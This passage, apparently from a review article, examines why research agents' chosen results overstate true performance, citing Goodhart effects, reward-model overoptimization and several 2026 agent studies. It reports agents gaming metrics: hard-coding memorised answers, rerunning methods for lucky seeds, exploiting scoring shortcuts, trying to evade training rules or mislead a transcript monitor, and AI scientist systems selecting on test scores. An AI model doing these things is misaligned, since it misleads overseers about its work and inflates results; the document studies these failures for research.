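| One session for the whole 24 hours | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| New sessions, each improving the latest candidate | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| New sessions, each improving the highest-scoring candidate | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| New sessions, balancing high scores against less-explored candidates | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent sessions, each starting from scratch | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

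Independent sessions found candidates about as good as those from the single long session, but lost 6.8 points by choosing badly among them. A smaller selection loss does not always mean a better final choice. Repeatedly improving the latest candidate lost only 2.2 points because it found fewer good candidates, and its final choice was worse than that of the method that lost 4 points.

Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that mixing validation methods widens the gap. The single session usually scored all its candidates with the same validation code, so the scores were comparable. Each independent session designed its own validation split, so the harness had to rank scores that were not on the same scale. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should grow with the number of validation methods rather than the number of candidates.

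Some of their other results fit the idea without confirming it. On a subset of 14 tasks, running three long sessions in parallel instead of one widened the gap from 2.8 points to 4.0. In a 12-hour version, where the harness also sent the agent reminders of the time, the gap widened from 4.3 to 10.6. But three sessions produce more candidates as well as more validation methods, so either could have widened the gap.

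They also tried three remedies with independent sessions and a 12-hour budget:

| Remedy | Chosen | Best found | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written rules for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A shared simple solution as the starting point | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| A fixed validation split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The shared starting point, which gave every session the same validation code, most narrowed the gap between the best candidate and the chosen one. The gap narrowed because the best candidate got worse, and the chosen one did not improve. Written rules gave the highest score for the chosen candidate, but the confidence intervals for all four rows overlap.

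The hidden split result is evidence against the mixing hypothesis. The split put every candidate on the same scale, so it should have removed most of the gap if incomparable scores were the main cause, but the gap fell only from 5.4 to 4.5. Perhaps the shared starting point worked mainly by making the candidates more alike, so that picking the wrong one made less difference. The intervals are too wide to rule out the mixing hypothesis, though.

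They also seem to contradict AIRA2, where a similar protocol added 15 points after a day. This is probably partly because AIRA2 used its scores to steer the search as well as to make the final choice. Independent sessions don't use each other's scores, so a hidden split could improve only the final choice. Each session could last up to six hours, so a 12-hour budget produced few candidates, which limited the harm a faulty score could do. The hidden split also left less data for training, which may have offset some of the benefit. Brilliantov and colleagues regard the hidden split as an upper limit on what splitting the data in advance can achieve, because a person had to write the splitting program for each task.

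Faults in MLE-bench may have distorted these gaps. Brilliantov and colleagues list three tasks whose files revealed test answers and one that lacked data the agent needed. The benchmark's maintainers knew about these faults but left them in place to keep old leaderboard results valid. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the tasks for their comparison with other research agents and for the runs on 14 tasks, but the two tables above come from the original versions. A script that uses leaked answers can do extremely well on the test without a high validation score, which would look like a selection gap.

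### Fixed or reshuffled splits

Nagler and colleagues found that drawing a new random split for each candidate often gives a better final model, which appears to conflict with AIRA2's use of a fixed split. But in their experiments, one program drew all the splits at random, kept them the same size and scored every candidate the same way. An agent that writes its own evaluation code can change how much data it holds out or how it calculates the metric, and it can accidentally let the model train on the validation examples. These errors do not average out to zero, and they differ between candidates, so a bad candidate can rank first.

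The reshuffling results also make it less likely that lucky splits were the main problem in the earlier agents, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest. Those agents were instructed to use five-fold cross-validation, where redrawing the split makes little difference. If their scripts did so, faulty or inconsistent evaluation code better explains a 15-point gap.

Reshuffling is also harder to combine with hidden labels. In AIRA2, the agent can read its training data. If the split changed for each candidate, examples from one round's search set would appear with their labels in the next round's training data, and after enough rounds the agent could have seen nearly all the labels. To prevent this, the harness would have to train each candidate itself, on data the agent could not read. The agent could then no longer examine the data or debug its code on it, and those tasks are much of what newer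 coding agents do well.

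## When a higher score stops meaning a better result

Hidden labels and a fixed split make a score more accurate, but the metric may still measure the wrong thing. This second gap, between a candidate's population score and the target, was 3.5 points in the spam filter example. More test data of the same kind cannot close it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a metric can break its link with the target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but need different checks.

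### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A regressional effect occurs because the metric equals the target plus some error, so choosing a high score also tends to choose a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for independent, normally distributed errors. (This is a different Gao from the first author of *AutoScientists*.) If the errors average zero,

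expected target = average target + (score − average score) × t² / (t² + s²)

Here t is the spread of the target across candidates and s is the spread of the error. The last factor is the real share from the winner's curse, but the errors can have a different source. Averaging over more seeds and test items shrinks the winner's curse, but it doesn't remove errors that belong to the candidate and recur in every run. Suppose training scripts' gains in a long training run have a spread of 1 point, and their gains in autoresearch's five minutes differ from these by an unrelated error, also with a spread of 1 point. Half of the winner's lead would then disappear in long training, even if a researcher had averaged the five-minute score over a thousand seeds.

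The 2019 essay *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies the correction. A researcher multiplies the winner's lead by the factor above, but must measure the target itself for at least some candidates to estimate that factor.

The other kinds are easier to see in reward models, which developers train to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The model learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. This is called an extremal effect because selection has moved the candidates into a range where the old relationship fails. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when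 a short one would have been better. An extremal effect can also occur because the relationship changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for.

Causal Goodhart effects can appear even at ordinary lengths. Informative answers tend to be long, so picking the longest of several existing answers tends to find a good one, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. A research loop edits code, which is closer to rewriting an answer than to picking one, so a correlation across past experiments may not hold after its edits. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the metric as causal, as when a teacher changes the grades. A script that accidentally tests a model on its training examples similarly raises the score without improving the model.

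Adversarial effects involve another agent that responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly invented, of colonial authorities in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding the snakes. A coding agent told to lower an error score is in a similar position to the breeders, because its instructions tie the reward to the score. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

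### One exploit in a hundred candidates

An extremal effect that is unlikely on any one try becomes likely over a long search, just as a rare bug in evaluation code does. If one candidate in 100 exploits a quirk of the metric and outscores every honest candidate, the chance that the winner is an exploit after N tries is

1 − 0.99^N

The harm from exploits depends on their true gains. Suppose honest candidates have true gains with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the metric measures those gains perfectly, and exploits have a true gain of 0. The winner's expected true gain is then 0.99^N × m(N), where m(N) is again the expected maximum of N normal draws.

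| Tries | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Winner's expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.14 |

In the simple model of the winner's curse, more tries always raised the real gain, but here the real gain peaks at a little over 20 tries and then falls towards zero. A final test set would not reveal the problem, because the exploit works just as well on new data. If every score were shrunk by the same factor, the exploit would still have the highest score.

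The calculation treats the tries as independent, which may be too optimistic for an agent that reads its own results. If a partial exploit raised the score slightly, the agent would know where to look for the rest of it.

### The best-of-n curve

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this sort in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of its labels. They then generated n answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy score, and checked what the large model thought of it. They called this second number the gold score, and it followed the formula

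gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far picking the best of n shifts the distribution of answers. α is the rate at which the gold score first rises with d, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

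The gold score takes far more tries to fall back to its starting level than to reach its peak. If it peaks at the best of 100 answers, then under the formula it returns to that level at about the best of 5 million.

Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, because under the regressional formula the expected target always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal effects. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on more labels gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than chance. The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment did not measure any gap between that model and real people.

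They found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the proxy's training data contain M comparisons and K is a limit on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and gold scores from a 70-billion-parameter model, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1. Ignoring constants, the paper's bounds imply that extra tries stop helping once n reaches somewhere between √M and M, where M is the number of comparisons. More comparisons raise that limit, but the gain grows very slowly. Doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

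Some research loops use a fitted model as their metric, such as an automatic judge of written reports. The number of candidates such a loop can usefully try would depend on how many human judgements the judge was fitted to. A metric such as bits per byte isn't fitted to human judgements, so it has no M and the rule doesn't apply to it directly.

### Heavy-tailed and dependent errors

The amount of selection that is safe also depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as the target plus an independent error and study how the expected target changes as the required score rises without limit. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and normal errors are light-tailed.

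If the error has a light enough tail, as a normally distributed error does, and the target has no upper limit, the target's expected value also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the target's expected value falls back to its value for a random candidate.

This happens because the most likely way to reach a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal distributions, two moderately large values are more likely than one extreme value, so a top scorer usually has both a good target and an error in its favor. With heavy-tailed errors, a single extreme error is the more likely explanation, and it gives a researcher no information about the target. The result is then as bad as choosing at random, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic. It cannot be worse while the errors are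 independent of the target, because a better target never lowers a candidate's chance of passing. The one-in-100 exploits have the same effect, returning the winner's expected gain to zero, the average for all candidates.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, using 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous, and a deliberate search for extreme rewards found only small ones. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues caution that errors are probably not independent of the target in practice and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

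*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds that the correlation between score and target can turn negative among the top scorers when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the errors are independent of the target. In one of their examples, large errors occur with low target values, and selecting hard on the score drives the expected target to its minimum, well below what a random choice would give.

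In their other example, the target and the error are both normally distributed and may be correlated, and the target varies more than the error. As selection gets stricter, the target keeps improving, but its correlation with the score among the remaining candidates falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. It could mislead someone who checks a loop by comparing its ten finalists on the target, because the finalists' scores are so similar that the errors largely decide their order. A weak correlation among them therefore doesn't mean that the metric has failed.

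### The Little Scientist

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tracked how a research loop's candidate algorithms scored on both a proxy and a more realistic benchmark. Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by attaching to short patterns in DNA, and an algorithm has to work out each protein's pattern from stretches of DNA where the protein attaches. Smith first built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, test it and explain any surprise. Its algorithm beat STREME, a standard tool, with a mean ROC AUC of 0.842 against 0.803 on 132 datasets.

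Smith then ran a preregistered experiment to find out which parts of the procedure had helped. He or she compared ten versions of the loop, with ten runs of each, on their first 15 scored attempts. All versions used the same proxy, a score over 15 synthetic transcription factors. Smith then rescored 256 saved algorithms on a held-out benchmark of 53 real factors, where the algorithms had to tell binding sites from random stretches of human DNA.

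For comparison, Smith collected single attempts, in which the same language model wrote one algorithm from a prompt, with no earlier scores to learn from. One pool of 114 attempts used the prompt for the full procedure, and a second pool of 88 used a prompt without the scientific-method steps.

The loop with the shortest prompt scored highest on the proxy. Its prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, the starting code and the last attempt. Its top run reached 0.999, while the best single attempt reached 0.869. This advantage disappeared on the held-out benchmark, where the short-prompt loop's best algorithm scored 0.874, the best single attempt 0.876 and the full procedure's best 0.877. The single attempt that did best on the benchmark had scored only 0.802 on the proxy, so anyone selecting on the proxy would have passed it over.

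In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 midway and then fell to 0.699, while the agent raised the proxy to 1.019. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the proxy must include something else, perhaps the speed bonus mentioned in Smith's diagnostics. Smith describes the drop in the held-out score as the steepest within any run, so it is an extreme case. In the short-prompt loop, the held-out score rose from 0.859 to 0.874 around the middle of the search.

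Three open-source programs that evolve populations of algorithms showed a similar pattern. Their mid-run algorithms did about as well as the loops' best, but final versions with proxy scores near 1 scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the held-out benchmark or returned nothing on real data. The best held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from an evolutionary run whose proxy score peaked at only 0.836. Two repeats of that setup scored 0.805 and 0.702. Held-out scores were lower in the repeats with higher proxy peaks, but three runs are too few to establish a trend.

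Smith also showed that the failure doesn't require iteration. He simulated drawing N single attempts, choosing the one with the best proxy score, and looking up its held-out score. As N grew, the winner's held-out score fell in the first pool but rose and then levelled off in the second.

The fall in the first pool came from one algorithm, which had the highest proxy score of the 114 but did badly on the held-out benchmark. A random sample of 100, drawn with replacement, would include it 59% of the time, close to the 63% in the worked example. The second pool may lack such an algorithm only by chance. If such algorithms turn up once in 114 attempts, the 83 that Smith scored from the second pool would include none 48% of the time. The simulation therefore shows that selection alone can cause the failure, but it doesn't show that the second prompt is safer.

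Smith's proxy had fewer transcription factors than the held-out benchmark, and they were synthetic, so the collapse may reflect both differences. Scoring the same algorithms on fresh synthetic factors would separate the two effects. A drop in score there would suggest overfitting to the original 15, and a further drop on real factors would suggest a mismatch between synthetic and real data.

All this evidence comes from one author, one language model (GLM-4.7) and one problem. Smith concludes that research agents mostly sample and recombine what they learned in training, but says that loops might do better on another problem.

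### Memorised answers and Quran recitation

Some agents exploit an obvious loophole in a metric and others do not. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on a task from a real app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The agents had to write a program that identifies which verses appear in a noisy speech-recognition transcript and splits the transcript by verse. The score, where lower was better, was the sum of three errors: wrong verses, wrong splits, and failure to reject recordings that were not recitation. A program that rejected everything scored 2.

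Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the loop scored every program on the same 258 recordings it was optimising on, and its failure reports included the correct verse numbers. Claude's runs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007.

After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude stopped at about that point and refused to write special cases for single recordings. Codex carried on and wrote answers into its code. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 distinct six-digit verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program linked one garbled transcript directly to its verse.

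In the second study, the researchers held back 107 recordings and told the agents about this. They also stopped printing the correct answers and isolated the runs from one another. After these changes, the agents no longer hard-coded verse numbers.

| Average error | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, recordings used in the search | 0.069 | 0.020 |
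| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, leaving out the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's held-out total was poor because of a single mistake. Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitation, so when one Codex program accepted one of them, its error rose by 0.5. Getting both the verses and the split completely wrong in about 26 of the 105 recitations would raise the error by the same amount. In a headline result, Askarbekuly and colleagues report that the gap between search and held-out error was 4.5 times as large for Codex as for Claude. Without the mistake, it would have been about 1.2 times as large.

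Codex, the agent that had pursued the metric hardest, wrote the better program for the main part of the task, although the researchers had expected its programs to transfer badly. Its last experiments on the search data seem to have been wasted but did no harm. The best program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it has since replaced.

Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude a generaliser and Codex a metric-maximiser, but stress that these labels describe the programs from this experiment rather than lasting traits. That caution is sensible, since each agent had three runs. They also changed four things between the studies, so we can't tell which change stopped the memorisation.

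Memorised answers belong mainly to the first gap, because new recordings expose them. The fixed weight on the rejection error, which the researchers call a defect in their metric, belongs to the second, because a larger test set scored with the same formula would still apply that weight, however much the error matters to users.

### Averages that hide damage

An average can also rise while the result gets worse for one part of the data. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe an agent that was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns, so the obvious change was to add a term that lowers predicted burning everywhere. But that term can also suppress predicted fires in northern (boreal) forests, which do burn.

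The agent produced two versions of the change:

| Version | Overall score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive version scores 0.0007 higher overall, which is within the noise, but 0.082 lower on boreal forests. An average dilutes regional damage. In a mean over 20 equally weighted regions, a fall of 0.08 in one region lowers the mean by only 0.004, and gains of just over 0.004 in each of the other regions cancel it. More data would make the average more precise but still not show where the damage was.

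Srinivasan and Paragiri used a second language model, outside the agent's session, to review the regional results. The reviewer rejected the aggressive version, and the run kept the gentler one. They argue that an agent is badly placed to question the score it is optimising, and that a prompt has no effect once the agent has stopped. Their clearest evidence is this single run, in which the reviewer used the same underlying model as the agent. The run shows that a separate review can catch such a case, but not how often it would.

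Checking every region also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent regions and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, a harmless change would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Before the search starts, researchers can reduce this risk by naming the few regions that must not get worse.

### Early warning signs

A second measurement that is closer to the target and hidden from the loop gives the most direct warning. Scoring the collapsing run's best algorithm on the 53 real factors every few rounds would have shown Smith the fall from 0.844 while the better version was still in the log. Such checks can be infrequent, but a researcher who uses them to choose which version to keep needs other data for the final test.

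A gradual failure can show up before the target starts to fall. If the effects are purely regressional and the errors are normal, the target's gain stays a fixed fraction of the score's gain. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score rises ever more slowly from the start, and its slope has halved halfway to the peak. If the peak is at the best of 100, the halfway point is at about the best of 6. A falling fraction is therefore an early sign of this failure, although it can also mean that the loop has used up the large improvements and is now selecting mostly noise.

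A rare exploit comes without that warning and is more likely to appear as a jump in the score. Among 100 independent, normally distributed scores, the highest leads the second by an average of only 0.36 standard deviations, so a lead of two or three standard deviations is a good reason to read the code, as is a score far above anything that independent attempts reach. In Smith's pools, the proxy and the held-out score rose together for most attempts but stopped doing so at about 0.87, near the top of what single attempts achieved. A real breakthrough would also produce a jump, so a jump alone is no reason to reject the candidate.

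Some checks on the code are quick enough to run after every round. Askarbekuly and colleagues used a short script to count six-digit numbers, which worked because they knew what a memorised answer would look like in their task. Branches that apply to a single example and growing lists of constants are more general signs of memorisation.

Runs that are supposed to be independent can also share information. One Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished solution through their shared version-control history, so the researchers discarded the Codex run and started again. In Smith's study, two single attempts submitted identical copies of a loop's winning algorithm after a leak let them read the leaderboard. Researchers should check what each run could read before treating matching code from separate runs as strong confirmation of a result.

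## Reruns, lucky seeds and shortcuts in automated alignment research

An agent can exploit a noisy score by rerunning the same method until it gets a high one. Suppose a method would score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of five runs would average 72.3, and the best of 20 would average 73.7. If a leaderboard keeps only the highest score, a bad rerun does not lower the agent's result and uses only computing time. Late in a search, when a new idea might gain half a point, rerunning an old one can raise the score faster.

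Running an experiment several times is good practice if the agent reports the average. In two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents kept the best run instead. The agents were working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this by putting a weak model in the human's place. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to end up better than its teacher. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

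PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% has a PGR of 0.5. With this 20-point gap, each percentage point the student gains by luck adds 0.05 to the PGR.

The agents worked on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four known methods on it and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

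The agents could not read the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set, in effect, a search set. Part of the test set came from different sources, to check that methods worked on unfamiliar data, but the agents received scores on that part too.

In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated. Some of the winning model's lead comes from the particular test examples and will disappear on new ones. The rest may be real, because a good seed can give a model better weights, but that advantage belongs to one trained model and doesn't change the method's population score. Someone who needs only one good model can still sensibly train 20 and choose one on a selection set. Another of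 the agents' methods used its seeds properly, by training with 16 of them and combining the predictions, and reached a PGR of 0.93.

Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed these tactics only when the cap was as low as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tactics. This is partly to be expected from the winner's curse, because the luck in the best score shrinks only slowly as the number of runs falls.

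The agents also found other shortcuts, which exploited the scoring system or the datasets instead of solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of them, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Out-of-distribution test questions did not reliably expose the shortcuts. In maths and coding, methods that relied on patterns in a dataset also did well on its out-of-distribution questions, presumably because these had the same patterns.

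Tests on entirely new datasets were more informative. Wen and colleagues took two ideas that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. Lucky seeds on the chat data could not produce gains on maths, so the best idea must contain a real improvement, although tuning its settings may have inflated the new scores somewhat.

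Wen and colleagues also used one of the agents' ideas to train Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of prompting it to pick the better reply. Anthropic describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, not the method that scored 0.97. The trial is therefore no evidence about the higher-scoring method.

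### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study with more safeguards. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For each attempt, an agent wrote down a training method before seeing any results, then used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on examples the agent never saw.

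Each failure had a suite of three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, its geometric mean is 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others.

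Chen and colleagues kept two checks outside the search. They used the first, an unseen benchmark, to choose among the leading methods for each failure. The second, Petri, was the final test, and they did not use its scores to select anything. Petri is an open-source auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

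Both checks support the main result. Before any selection on the unseen benchmark, the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods did nothing, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That test required new training runs, so it also guards against lucky seeds.

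The size of the gains is less certain. Chen and colleagues say that each winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. They raise this about their comparison with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. Anthropic's summary of the study shows how the comparison can mislead. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several searches, while the second averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

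Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions on two of the leaderboards. The table gives the Petri scores, where lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner did no better than the median method. Luck in the top scores would produce this pattern, but so would benchmarks that stop measuring anything useful above a certain score. Chen and colleagues leave open whether progress plateaued or only slowed, because four methods on two failures are too few to tell.

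### Deliberate reruns

After the searches ended, a language model read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged suspected cheating. A second review confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other 13, the agent tried to get around the rules on training data or to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became one of the study's reported methods.

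The safeguards may have steered agents towards reruns. Before each training run, another monitor checked the code against the rules. Its approval applied to that exact code, so rerunning unchanged code would need no new approval. The monitor that read the transcripts counted picking the best of many seeds as cheating, but the hard rules that Chen and colleagues list from the agents' briefing do not mention it. Some agents may not have known that this was forbidden.

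With so few reruns, honest searching probably added more luck than rerunning did. If all 150 methods in a search were equally good, the winner's score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and two or three reruns would barely change that. Reruns matter more when only a few methods are near the top, because each rerun gives a leading method another chance at a lucky score.

The count also depends on what the monitor could recognise. An agent could change one unimportant setting between runs and get a new random result without repeating the same code. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

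### Optimising a single benchmark

To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection team with only one. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the other two in the suite, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse. Its score would have been zero under the geometric mean over all three.

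The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the unseen benchmark, almost as much as on the one it was optimised for. A researcher who had checked only the unseen benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised well. Testing on one unseen benchmark can therefore miss this kind of failure if that benchmark resembles the one used in the search.

A larger test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents worked on optimising a benchmark, with a different benchmark for each team. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its benchmark, depending on the team. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three held-out measures, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three.

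The agents never saw the test examples, so they had not memorised the answers. A single jailbreak benchmark is also open to a Goodhart effect, because it gives credit for refusing everything. On two of the benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check on whether the model refuses harmless requests closed 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

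### The capability gate

A model that refuses or hedges more can look safer while becoming less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows instructions exactly. A method failed this capability gate if, on any of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

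For two such intervals to separate, the drop must exceed

1.96 × (standard error of the old score + standard error of the new score)

With 200 questions and accuracy near 70%, each standard error is about 3.2 points, so a method could lose over 12 points and still pass the gate. Chen and colleagues put the largest loss that could pass at roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that the gate can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. A proper test would pass a method only if there were evidence that nothing got worse.

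For each of the ten failures, the reported method lowered instruction-following scores, and in five cases the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass on its own, but ten out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though the cases are not fully independent because they used the same prompts and only five different untrained models. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight cases and maths scores in seven, though one method lost 10 points on maths. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the study's appendix contradicts this.

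Selection makes a lenient gate more harmful. The score gives no credit for instruction-following, so a method that sacrifices some of it for safety will rank higher as long as it passes the gate. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving ten safety measures at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, with a gate against refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0, failed this gate, and the winner, the best submission that passed, scored only 21.6. The limit was an over-refusal rating of 1.024, where lower is better. The winner's rating was 1.047, and it passed only because its confidence interval reached down to exactly 1.024. When several candidates are near a limit, the search can select one whose gate measurement was lucky.

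That experiment used Petri to score the search itself, so its Petri results are not an independent test like those in the main study.

### Choosing which result to report

Some systems select on test scores by design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them. Each system decides which experiment to develop or report using an internal reward function that has access to the test results.

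Luo and colleagues gave the systems a synthetic task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training. From the logs of each of 20 projects, they picked five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on validation had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. Each system made 200 choices in each version.

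| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems shifted towards candidates with high test scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score about half the time, having never chosen it before the reversal. It considers all five candidates together, which may make differences in test score more noticeable, while Agent Laboratory scores them one at a time. Luo and colleagues made the validation and test scores conflict much more than they normally would, so their figures show that test scores influence the choice but not how much this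 inflates a typical result.

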